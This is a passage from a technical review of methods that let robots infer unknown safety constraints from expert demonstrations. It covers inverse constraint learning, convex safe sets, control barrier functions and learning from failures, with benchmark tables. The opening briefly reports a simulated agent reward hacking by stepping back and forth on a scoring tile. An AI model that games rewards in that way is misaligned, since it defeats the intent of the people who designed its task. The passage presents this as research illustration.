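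One experiment dealt with reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and received 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile. An ordinary agent stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert, who drove around the track. The ICRL agent learned to drive like the expert. ICRL infers a hidden rule when the expert gives up reward, and that rule need not concern safety.

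Anwar and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot and a four-legged one whose state has 113 numbers. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint forbade them to move back past a certain line. For comparison, they built a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to distinguish the learner from the expert and adds the network's output to the learner's reward. Their own method and the GAIL variant both matched the expert's performance. A simple classifier, trained once to distinguish expert runs from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

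The results differed when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints from the four-legged robot on a copy with two legs disabled and on a simple point-shaped robot whose task was to move in a circle. Only the ICRL constraint allowed both robots to reach expert-level performance. Under the other two constraints, the robots never crossed the forbidden line but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the line, probably because those constraints also ruled out many harmless states. The GAIL variant had not shown this problem on the original task.

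The forbidden line was in the same place for every robot, so this transfer is easier than one where the safe boundary depends on how fast the robot can stop. For the point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the constraint using only map coordinates.

### A game played over many tasks

The penalty on ζ discourages excessive bans, but someone has to choose its size. Kim and colleagues showed in 2023 that demonstrations of other tasks can largely serve the same purpose.

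They start with a single task. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f over a run of policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c}\,\big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]\le 0 .$$

The learner should earn as much reward r as possible without incurring a higher cost than the expert under any candidate constraint c. Kim and colleagues treat this as a game between two algorithms. In round i, one of them trains a policy π_i to maximise reward under the current constraint c_i, with the expert's own cost as the limit. The other then chooses the constraint that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert:

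$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]-\mathcal{R}(c).$$

Here T is the length of a run, and the term ℛ(c) keeps the choice from swinging widely between rounds.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from this process leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy may break the true constraint slightly more than the expert does, but the excess shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The theorem assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but it does not require the expert to be optimal. It also does not guarantee that the process will recover the true constraint, since several constraints can fit the same demonstrations.

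When the demonstrations cover only one task, the game can still produce a constraint that forbids safe states. Reinforcement learning commonly adds randomness to the policy, so the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach. Penalizing any state that the expert never visited then distinguishes the learner from the expert slightly better, even if the state is safe. For example, if all the recordings show trips to the packing table, the learned constraint might forbid entering the loading dock.

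The multi-task version uses K tasks with the same dynamics and the same constraint but different rewards:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^{k},\,r^{k}-\lambda^{k}c)-J(\pi^{k},\,r^{k}-\lambda^{k}c)\Big].$$

Each task has its own expert, learner and weight λ, which determines how strongly the constraint counts against the reward, but all tasks share one constraint c. The algorithm considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. If one driver delivers to the loading dock, the constraint therefore cannot forbid the dock on any task. The slippery aisle stays forbidden because no driver enters it on any task, even when it would save time.

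Identifying the constraint exactly would take many experts. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward if the constraint is removed. The 5 by 5 grid in the previous section, with eight moves per cell, would need about 200 expert policies.

Their other, more practical guarantee is that if tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, enough of them will produce a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the run length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee does not cover a delivery to a part of the building that no task in that distribution reaches.

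In the single-task experiments, a four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a slanted line. Kim and colleagues considered only constraints that were linear functions of speed or position, and the learned constraints converged to the true ones. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the learner got more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

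In the multi-task test, the robot had to cross a maze to reach ten goals, each a separate task. The learner trained in a version of the maze without information about the walls and never interacted with the real one. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts' performance after one round.

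*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same multi-task game to train control barrier functions, which let a controller check whether an action would keep the system within its safe region.

### Measuring violations and uncertainty

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested their methods on their own environments and demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests with five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The highway scenes came from recordings of real traffic, but the demonstrations came from trained agents that knew the constraints. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers obey, so constraints learned from recordings of people could not have been checked against the true ones.

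The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the trained policy broke the true constraint. Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced the variational method along with the benchmark.

| Task | Anwar and colleagues | Variational method | GAIL variant | Classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running robot | 40 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Four-legged robot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 39 | 100 | 58 |
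| Walking robot | 19 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimming robot | 88 | 59 | 42 | 84 |
| Highway speed limit | 31 | 24 | 14 | 33 |
| Highway distance limit | 41 | 31 | 19 | 33 |

No method was best throughout, and low violation rates sometimes came with much lower reward. The GAIL variant broke the highway limits least often but collected far less reward than the variational method. Anwar and colleagues had reported expert-level performance on the running robot with the same position limit, but in this benchmark their method broke the limit in 40% of runs. The benchmark changed some of the reward functions, which may explain part of the difference.

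Liu, Luo and colleagues then added violations to 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. Violation rates in the trained policies rose significantly as more demonstrations contained violations. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Moderate random noise in the dynamics did less damage and sometimes reduced violations because it led to stricter constraints.

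The variational method estimates the uncertainty in its output for each action. Anwar and colleagues' network gives a single number, so an output of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any. The variational method instead outputs a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.025, so the first represents much more uncertainty. During training, the learner has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more cautious when the spread is wide.

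In their 2024 survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues describe several other ways to handle uncertainty. A Bayesian method by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) starts with a prior over sets of forbidden states and updates it with each demonstration. So far it has mainly been used in problems with discrete states. A method by Subramanian and colleagues (2024) searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence level chosen by the user. It can also help the user decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

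Other variants relax assumptions of the early methods. McPherson and colleagues (2021) extend the maximum-entropy approach to random dynamics by forbidding an action if its chance of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. Gaurav and colleagues (2023) infer soft constraints, so a demonstration that occasionally incurs cost need not rule out the constraint. Qiao and colleagues (2023) sort mixed demonstrations by type of expert and learn a separate constraint for each type.

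### Computing cost, instability and unsafe exploration

ICRL solves a reinforcement learning problem inside another learning problem. Each time the constraint changes, the learner needs more training, which Anwar and colleagues call very time-consuming. The multi-task game trains one policy per task in every round. Kim and colleagues say that training a policy under a constraint can take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

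Both groups found ways to save work. Anwar and colleagues update the constraint several times from the same runs. They weight each step to correct for the runs coming from an earlier policy, and stop once the old and new policies might differ too much. Removing either the weighting or the early stopping made results on the running robot worse. Kim and colleagues start each policy by copying the expert's recorded actions, so it needs less practice afterwards.

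Training can also oscillate. Constraints are often enforced by increasing a penalty weight while the policy violates them and reducing it afterwards. The weight can rise too far, making the policy overcautious, and then fall until violations return. Kim and colleagues dampen these swings with a method from control engineering that also accounts for how fast the violation is changing. Training also suffers when the expert's runs and the learner's overlap, because the updates then push the same safe states in opposite directions. According to the survey, Peng and Billard (2024) address this by first selecting states that are reliably unsafe and training the constraint only on those and the demonstrations. Some researchers argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough, without the inner constrained problem.

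Training in a simulator can make exploration safer. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two bridges, where the shorter one has a lion on it in the real world but not in the simulator. The simulated learner can cross the shorter bridge unharmed, and comparing its route with the expert's shows that the bridge is off limits. The warehouse robot could make its mistakes in a simulation with dry floors. The simulator must still be accurate enough in other respects, because if it allows a shortcut that no real vehicle could follow, the expert's not taking it is no evidence of a rule.

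Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that for some systems, such as industrial plants, even a simulator that omits the hazards is difficult to build. Zhang and colleagues point out that exploring on the real system is often costly or unsafe. An alternative is to learn entirely from a fixed dataset.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline ICRL, the learner cannot test a route and must work from recordings. Some come from experts, and others come from policies that may or may not have respected the constraint. ICSDICE, which Quan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses these recordings to estimate which kinds of behaviour would earn more reward than the expert's.

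As Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in their survey, the method works with *occupancy measures*. An occupancy measure ρ gives the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The better-paying ones form the set

$$\mathfrak{O}=\big\{\rho^{\pi}:\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[r(s,a)]>\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{E}}[r(s,a)]\big\},$$

where ρ^E belongs to the expert. If the expert is optimal under a hard constraint, every member of this set must include at least one forbidden state or action. A feasible cost function therefore gives a positive cost to at least one state-action pair in each member, choosing pairs that do not appear in the expert's runs.

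In the warehouse, a policy that takes the slippery aisle on half of its trips and the detour on the rest has an average return of −12. The experts' average is −14, so the policy must break the constraint somewhere. The detour is safe because the experts use it, so the violation must be in the aisle. The previous section applied the same argument about untaken shortcuts to individual runs, and here it applies to a policy's average behaviour.

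An offline method can easily overestimate the reward where it has little data. ICSDICE therefore penalises behaviour that strays too far from what the dataset covers. This makes it hard to assess a shortcut that is absent from the dataset.

Offline training avoids new accidents, but someone still has to produce the comparison recordings. A warehouse might already have suitable ones from inexperienced drivers, while a company deploying a new type of machine would have to create them. Zhang and colleagues object that producing such recordings requires running policies that nobody can guarantee are safe. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, instead generates the comparison runs in a learned model.

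### SafeQIL and the state of the methods in 2026

SafeQIL trains a policy to prefer states that resemble the demonstrations and to return to such states when it has left them. Papadopoulos and Vouros presented it in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* at a conference in May 2026.

A network called a discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations rather than from the learner's own runs. In broad terms, SafeQIL replaces the reward for a step with

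$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state with φ = 0.9, the agent keeps 90% of the task reward and receives a penalty of about 0.01. In an unfamiliar state with φ = 0.1, it keeps 10% and receives a penalty of about 2.1. The agent can still improve on the expert in familiar states, and it has an incentive to return to them from elsewhere. SafeQIL also lowers the estimated future reward of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the estimate for the closest demonstrated state.

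Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, using keyboard controls. They trained every method three times and compared the policies on a safety cost that was withheld from all the methods during training. The table gives the mean cost per run, with the mean reward in brackets. The variational method comes from the 2022 benchmark, and the unconstrained agent only maximises reward.

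| Task | SafeQIL | Variational method | Unconstrained agent | Human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within a boundary | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press the right button | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box to a goal | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

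SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. Its mean cost was also lower on every task than those of Anwar and colleagues' method and a form of GAIL. The variational method had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, though only marginally on box pushing, and its rewards on the last two were much worse. On the first task, the variational method had a higher cost than the unconstrained agent.

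SafeQIL and the variational method both did well on the circling task, where the only hazard is a boundary. Each earned slightly more reward than the human. The other tasks have scattered obstacles or require the robot to handle objects, and SafeQIL gave up much of the reward on them. On the button task its reward was negative, and its cost varied so much between the three training runs that the standard deviation exceeded the mean.

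The limit on unfamiliar states seems to make the results more consistent, but not safer on average. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the mean cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but its standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0. They also warn that the discriminator may be poorly calibrated in states far from the demonstrations, which can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

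The human demonstrators completed all four tasks at zero cost, and none of the trained agents achieved that on any of them.

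## Staying within behaviour already shown to be safe

A robot can avoid the slippery aisle without working out that it is forbidden. If it drives only where the warehouse drivers drove, and in much the same way, it takes the 14-second detour. It also stays away from the lift shaft, a hazard that cannot be inferred from the shortcuts the drivers didn't take. Several methods therefore estimate which behaviour is safe and treat everything else as off limits. The states or policies that such a method certifies as safe are its *safe set*.

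This approach assumes much less about the expert than inference from untaken shortcuts does. A robot that copies the detour does not need to know what the driver wanted or whether the driver chose well, because the route was safe either way. If the detour was unnecessary, the robot wastes four seconds per trip. Copying does not protect the robot from a new hazard in a familiar place, though, such as a leaking pipe on the detour.

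New deliveries never repeat old ones exactly, so the robot also needs a way to tell which new behaviour is still safe.

### Combining safe policies

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The method starts from the policies of several experts who obey the same constraints but may have different rewards. These rewards don't need to be known, and the safety guarantee holds even if the experts are far from optimal.

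CoCoRL describes each policy π by its *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The method assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ. The expected cost of a policy is then φ · **f**(π), and the policy is safe if this is at most the limit ε for every constraint.

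Now take two safe policies, and a third whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Its expected cost is the same weighted average of their costs:

$$\varphi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_3)=\lambda\,\varphi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\varphi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_2)\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

The third policy is safe because the average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. This makes the set of safe policies *convex*, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The argument holds for any weights, any limit and any number of constraints, so CoCoRL does not need them as inputs.

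The safe set is therefore the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the set of all their weighted averages. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the experts' points. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull satisfies the true constraints. Each flat side of the hull has the same mathematical form as a limit on expected cost, so a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can search the hull for the best policy for a new task.

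The guarantee holds only if the cost is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the only feature is sideways position, and the drivers pass a pillar one metre to the left on some runs and one metre to the right on others. A robot that drives straight into the pillar has an average position halfway between theirs, but the guarantee does not cover it because the cost of hitting the pillar is not proportional to sideways position. In a small grid, giving every combination of cell and action its own feature avoids this problem. Elsewhere, somebody has to choose features that capture what makes behaviour dangerous, which requires knowing something about the hazards in advance.

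The guarantee also concerns averages, so if the experts occasionally incur some cost, the robot may too. These averages must be estimated from recorded runs. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough runs per expert, the robot will probably exceed the true limits by no more than a small tolerance, but halving the tolerance takes about four times as many runs. With only one run per expert, the guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that every recorded run was safe in itself.

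### An example with two features

Suppose the features are speed and braking force, averaged over a trip and scaled from 0 to 1. One driver goes slowly but brakes hard, at (0.2, 0.6). Another goes fast and brakes gently, at (0.6, 0.2). Both drivers are safe, and a robot at (0.4, 0.4) is halfway between them, so CoCoRL certifies it as safe.

A robot at (0.6, 0.6) is as fast as one driver and brakes as hard as the other, but neither driver has shown that the combination is safe. Loads might topple when speed and braking add up to more than 0.8. The recordings don't rule this out, because both drivers are exactly at that limit.

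CoCoRL does not certify (0.1, 0.1) either, although a robot that drives slowly and hardly brakes looks gentler than both drivers. A rule that speed and braking must add up to *at least* 0.8 would fit the recordings equally well. Such a rule could be justified, because a robot like this could be blocking the forklifts behind it and failing to stop for people.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints under which that policy is unsafe and every expert's behaviour is still optimal. Their proof takes the sides of the hull as the true constraints. Any method that certifies a larger set from the safe demonstrations alone therefore risks certifying an unsafe policy.

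Additional knowledge can enlarge the set. If we know that more speed and more braking never make the robot safer, then (0.1, 0.1) must be safe, since it is lower than (0.2, 0.6) on both features. We still don't know whether (0.6, 0.6) is safe.

If we know that the experts are optimal, we can also prove that some policies are unsafe. Suppose the first driver's reward is a weighted sum of speed and braking, and the first driver scores higher on it than the second. Moving further in the direction from the second driver to the first, from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.7), would earn even more. A policy at (0.1, 0.7) must therefore break a constraint, by the argument about untaken shortcuts.

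### CoCoRL on grids and at a crossroads

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only to a limited extent. They drew the rewards, costs and limits at random and repeated the test 100 times. CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, and their rewards approached those of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The results held when the goals changed and when the researchers removed randomness from the agent's movements.

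Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits, which fits the paper's proof that such methods cannot guarantee safety in these problems. The researchers also built an idealised imitator that stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each new task. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed, then became unsafe because a stored policy can produce different feature totals under new dynamics. CoCoRL instead looks for a new policy whose totals are still within the hull.

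The second test used a simulated car at a crossroads with other traffic. Its features included position, speed and heading, along with indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so the designers had already named two hazards. The synthetic demonstrations varied in route and driving style. In one version, the demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight.

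CoCoRL's policies were safe in every version, and with about 200 demonstrations they also achieved high rewards. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then defaulted to standing still before the crossroads and received no reward. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and the distance to other cars.

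### Control barrier functions

CoCoRL certifies a whole policy by its averages. Control engineers often want to check each action instead, and for this they use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller applies the action u, then in every state of the safe set at least one available action must satisfy

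$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where α is a positive number. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The left side is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside and always takes actions that satisfy the condition therefore never leaves.

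Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres, and α is 0.5 per second. The condition limits the robot's speed to αh, which is 2 metres per second at 4 metres from the wall, 0.5 at 1 metre, and zero at the wall.

This choice of h works only if the robot can change speed instantly. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. One metre from the wall, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Subtracting the stopping distance from h excludes such states from the safe set. It can be very hard to find a function that accounts for all of a complicated machine's limits, which is one reason to learn the function from data.

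Once engineers have such a function, they can use it as a *safety filter* for any controller. The filter checks whether each action the controller proposes meets the condition and, if not, replaces it with the closest action that does. Finding the replacement is a small optimisation problem that takes about a millisecond to solve.

### Fitting a barrier function to expert data

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn a barrier function with a proof that it is valid. They assume known dynamics and recordings of safe states and the expert's actions in them. They draw a small ball of radius r around each recorded state, and together the balls form the region where the safe set may lie. They then surround that region with a thin layer of extra points. They label these points unsafe, although no failures have been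 observed there, to keep the safe set from extending beyond the data.

They then look for a smooth function h that meets three requirements:

1. At the recorded states, except those too close to the layer, h is at least some positive margin.
2. At the points in the layer, h is below zero by some margin.
3. At every recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin to spare.

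The expert's action is useful in the third requirement because it proves that at least one suitable action exists.

All of these requirements apply only at sample points, but the robot will mostly be in states between them. The proof covers those states by bounding how fast h can change. If h is at least m at a recorded state and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot fall below zero within a distance of m/L, so the guarantee requires r ≤ m/L. With m = 0.1 and L = 5, every point in the region must have a recorded state within 0.02. Similar bounds apply to the layer and to the barrier condition.

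The amount of data needed to meet these bounds can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten samples cover one dimension, six dimensions take a million. Experts reduce the amount needed by visiting only part of the space, but Robey and colleagues describe the exponential growth as undesirable. They also recommend that demonstrations show how to move away from danger. An expert who moves along the edge of the safe region leaves little margin for meeting the third requirement.

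The researchers verified that every condition of the theorem held on a two-dimensional system. They also trained a neural network on a six-dimensional task in which two simulated aircraft fly towards each other. One set of demonstrations came from an automatic controller and another from people playing a browser game. The function learned from each set kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. But the unsafe points in this task were states in which the aircraft were too close or nearly so, which means the researchers had used their knowledge of the hazard.

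*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to machines whose dynamics and sensors are only partly known, such as a car that estimates its position from a camera. Engineers must supply upper bounds on their models' errors. The filter then allows only actions that would satisfy the barrier condition even with the largest errors, so poorer models make it more restrictive.

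### Learning from images without a model

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) omits the proof so that it can work from camera images. A situation is "in distribution" if it resembles the training data. The method uses only images and actions from safe runs, which may come from different tasks and need not be optimal, but must not contain any state from which a crash is already inevitable.

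The method compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns how those numbers change with the robot's actions. A second model learns how likely the demonstrators were to take each action in each state. The method then picks actions the demonstrators would rarely have taken, simulates each one for a single time step, and labels the resulting state unsafe. It trains a barrier function to separate these states from the recorded ones. For example, if the demonstrators always turn left at the end of a corridor, the method labels the state just after driving straight on as unsafe, even though the training data contains no collisions.

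Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on controllers that ignored safety. In a simulated room with a square obstacle, a controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.72% of the time in collision or outside the room. With the filter, this fell to 0.28%. In a simulated corridor with four corners, a car whose controller only drove straight ahead spent 81.00% of the time in collision, and the filter reduced this to 1.56%.

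A simpler filter, which blocked any action the demonstrators were unlikely to take, left 2.48% and 8.78% at its strictest setting and changed the controllers' actions much more. Unlike this filter, the barrier function can allow an unusual action as long as the robot can still get back to familiar states. Castañeda and colleagues state that the method has no guarantee, because training encourages the barrier condition only at a finite set of points.

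### Using a controller that ignores the hazard

All of these methods have to invent their unsafe examples. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead gets them by comparing the demonstrations with a controller that would do the task well if there were no hazards. This assumes more, because someone has to supply the dynamics and a controller that the expert would follow wherever it was safe.

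The method learns a constraint much as Kim and colleagues' game does, but with the filtered controller as the learner. It then uses this constraint to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function on the labelled runs.

The table compares this combined method with Lindemann and colleagues' robust barrier function and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell gives the percentage of collisions, then the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

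| Task | Robust barrier function | Combined method | True labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at a fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the first three tasks, the combined method did nearly as well as if it had known the true labels. On the quadrotor, it still crashed in about one run in six, partly because it tried actions from a coarse grid to save training time. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%.

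The in-distribution barrier function did much worse here than in Castañeda and colleagues' own tests. Its collision rate was 2.8% on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor, and its success rate was 97.2% on the pendulum and 2.8% on the quadrotor. In a small state space full of expert data, even an unlikely action leads to a state next to one an expert visited, so the same area gets both labels. The two papers used different systems, and a method that works well with images may not suit a pendulum described by two numbers.

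### Safe data do not guarantee safe behaviour

Another approach is to train a robot on safe examples without using a safe set. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this with two large pretrained robot models. π0.5 turns images and instructions into movements, and Fast-WAM also learns during training to predict how a scene will change. Both controlled a simulated two-armed robot on four tasks, such as lifting a pot and hanging up a mug.

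For each task, the researchers set limits at the lowest and highest positions each of the 12 arm joints reached in the training data, so all the training data fell within them. They fine-tuned the models on those data and tested them in the same kind of environment. On average, π0.5 stayed within the limits on only 51.42% of steps and Fast-WAM on 22.99%. Adding limits on joint speed, set in the same way, lowered the figures to 48.09% and 20.01%.

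The limits follow the data so closely that even a tiny overshoot by one joint counts as a violation. If each joint were within its limits 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be within them on only 54% of steps. These violations were not accidents, and with no limits enforced the models still completed 75% and 83% of their tasks. Even so, the test shows that a model trained only on data from inside a boundary does not reliably stay inside it, which matters a great deal when a real hazard lies just beyond.

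ActSafeGuard enforces the limits directly. The models generate movements by starting from random numbers and gradually adjusting them, and ActSafeGuard shortens any adjustment that would cross a limit. It does this during training as well as in use, so the model can learn to work within the limits. With ActSafeGuard, every step complied, while the mean success rate rose from 75.25% to 80.25% for π0.5 and fell from 83.25% to 82.00% for Fast-WAM. Clipping the finished movements also made every step comply, with success rates of 77.25% for π0.5 and 79.50% for Fast-WAM.

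Enforcement is only as good as the limits, which people still have to specify, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Taking each joint's minimum and maximum produces a box, which permits more than a convex hull does. In the earlier example, the box around the two drivers runs from 0.2 to 0.6 on both features, so it includes the combination of high speed and hard braking that neither driver had shown to be safe. Similarly, two arm positions that are each familiar might make the arms collide when combined.

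### Whether such robots are too timid

A common objection is that a robot confined to demonstrated behaviour will be too cautious to be useful. The results above include examples. The robust barrier function prevented every collision between the point robot and the obstacle, but the robot reached its goal in fewer than one in ten runs. CoCoRL's car was safe when it stood still at the crossroads, but it made no progress.

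How much safe behaviour the robot rules out depends largely on how varied the demonstrations are. In Chou and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid, a robot that kept to the cells visited in the demonstrations would avoid at least 10 harmless cells after one demonstration, but at most one after four.

A single demonstration can help a lot if it differs enough from the others. In the example with two drivers, a demonstration that a parked robot is safe would add the point (0, 0). The hull would grow from a line to a triangle that contains (0.1, 0.1). The demonstrations do not have to include the new behaviour. CoCoRL's car learned to go straight on from examples of left and right turns.

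Lindner and colleagues also prove that the expected loss from this caution approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. The loss is the difference in reward between the best safe policy and the best policy in the hull. If the experts are optimal, each for a different reward, their policies lie at the corners of the true safe set. The robot loses nothing on a new task once the demonstrations include the best corner for that task. The expected loss also approaches zero if the experts only tend to prefer better policies.

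By the theorem, if the true safe set has 10 corners, 459 demonstrations are enough to reduce the chance of any loss on a new task to 10%. With 10 constraints and 10 features, the set could have on the order of 100,000 corners, and the same formula gives nearly 14 million demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and the driving test needed only about 200.

The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks. More recordings of ordinary deliveries will make the robot better at them, but will not help it with a job that takes it somewhere no driver has been. It would have to refuse such a job until someone demonstrated it, even if the route was safe.

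## Learning from failures, interventions and near misses

If no driver has ever used a certain corridor, a robot cannot learn from recordings of safe runs whether the corridor is dangerous or merely leads nowhere useful, but a crash there would show that it is dangerous. Likewise, a crash in one of the two unresolved cells of Chou and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid would have shown that the cell was forbidden, which no further demonstration could do.

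Inferring a hazard from a failure also requires fewer assumptions about people than inferring one from a shortcut they didn't take, because a wrecked robot is evidence of danger whatever its driver wanted. A failure can even reveal a new kind of hazard, as when a trolley rolls into the open lift shaft after thousands of safe deliveries that gave no sign of the danger.

The drawback is that something has to go wrong first. A *near miss*, an event that came close to harm without causing it, gives similar information. A robot that skids in the slippery aisle but stops just short of a rack has found the danger and can still deliver its parcel. Near misses are also much more common than accidents.

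A recording of a failure doesn't show which action was the mistake. Once a robot is too close to a wall to stop, its last few actions before the crash may be no worse than the alternatives. The recording ends in the *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened, but the robot has to learn to stay out of the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

### Using failures to lower the value of an action

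A program that learns by copying recorded actions should not copy the ones that led to a crash. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, therefore train two networks on different data. The first, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action, counting a collision as a large penalty. It learns from successes and failures. The second is the policy, which learns only from successes but gives some of them more weight than others. It minimises

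$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{successes}}\Big[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Q is the critic's estimate of the value of taking action a in state s, and V is its estimate of the value of the state. The *advantage*, A = Q − V, measures how good the action is for that state. With β = 1, the setting used in the experiments, an action whose advantage is one point lower gets 37% as much weight.

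Suppose two drivers got past a stack of pallets, one with room to spare and the other almost touching it. Recordings of robots that hit the stack lower the critic's estimate for passing close to it, so the policy mostly copies the first driver.

The researchers collected 200,000 steps from a simulated robot with a laser range finder as a trained controller drove it through one cluttered room. Of these steps, 90% came from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. When training the critic, they drew only 1.5% of each batch from the collisions to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. They then tested the policies in that room and two others.

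| Training | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures for the critic only | 10.89% | 85.33% |
| Same algorithm, successes only | 12.33% | 83.27% |
| Plain copying of successes | 13.11% | 82.22% |
| Same algorithm, all data mixed together | 14.80% | 80.80% |

Mixing in the failures indiscriminately made the robot less safe than leaving them out. The fairest measure of what the failures contributed is the algorithm's gain of 1.4 percentage points over the same algorithm trained only on successes. With standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.7 points, that gain could be due to chance. In the hardest room, the best policy still collided on one run in four.

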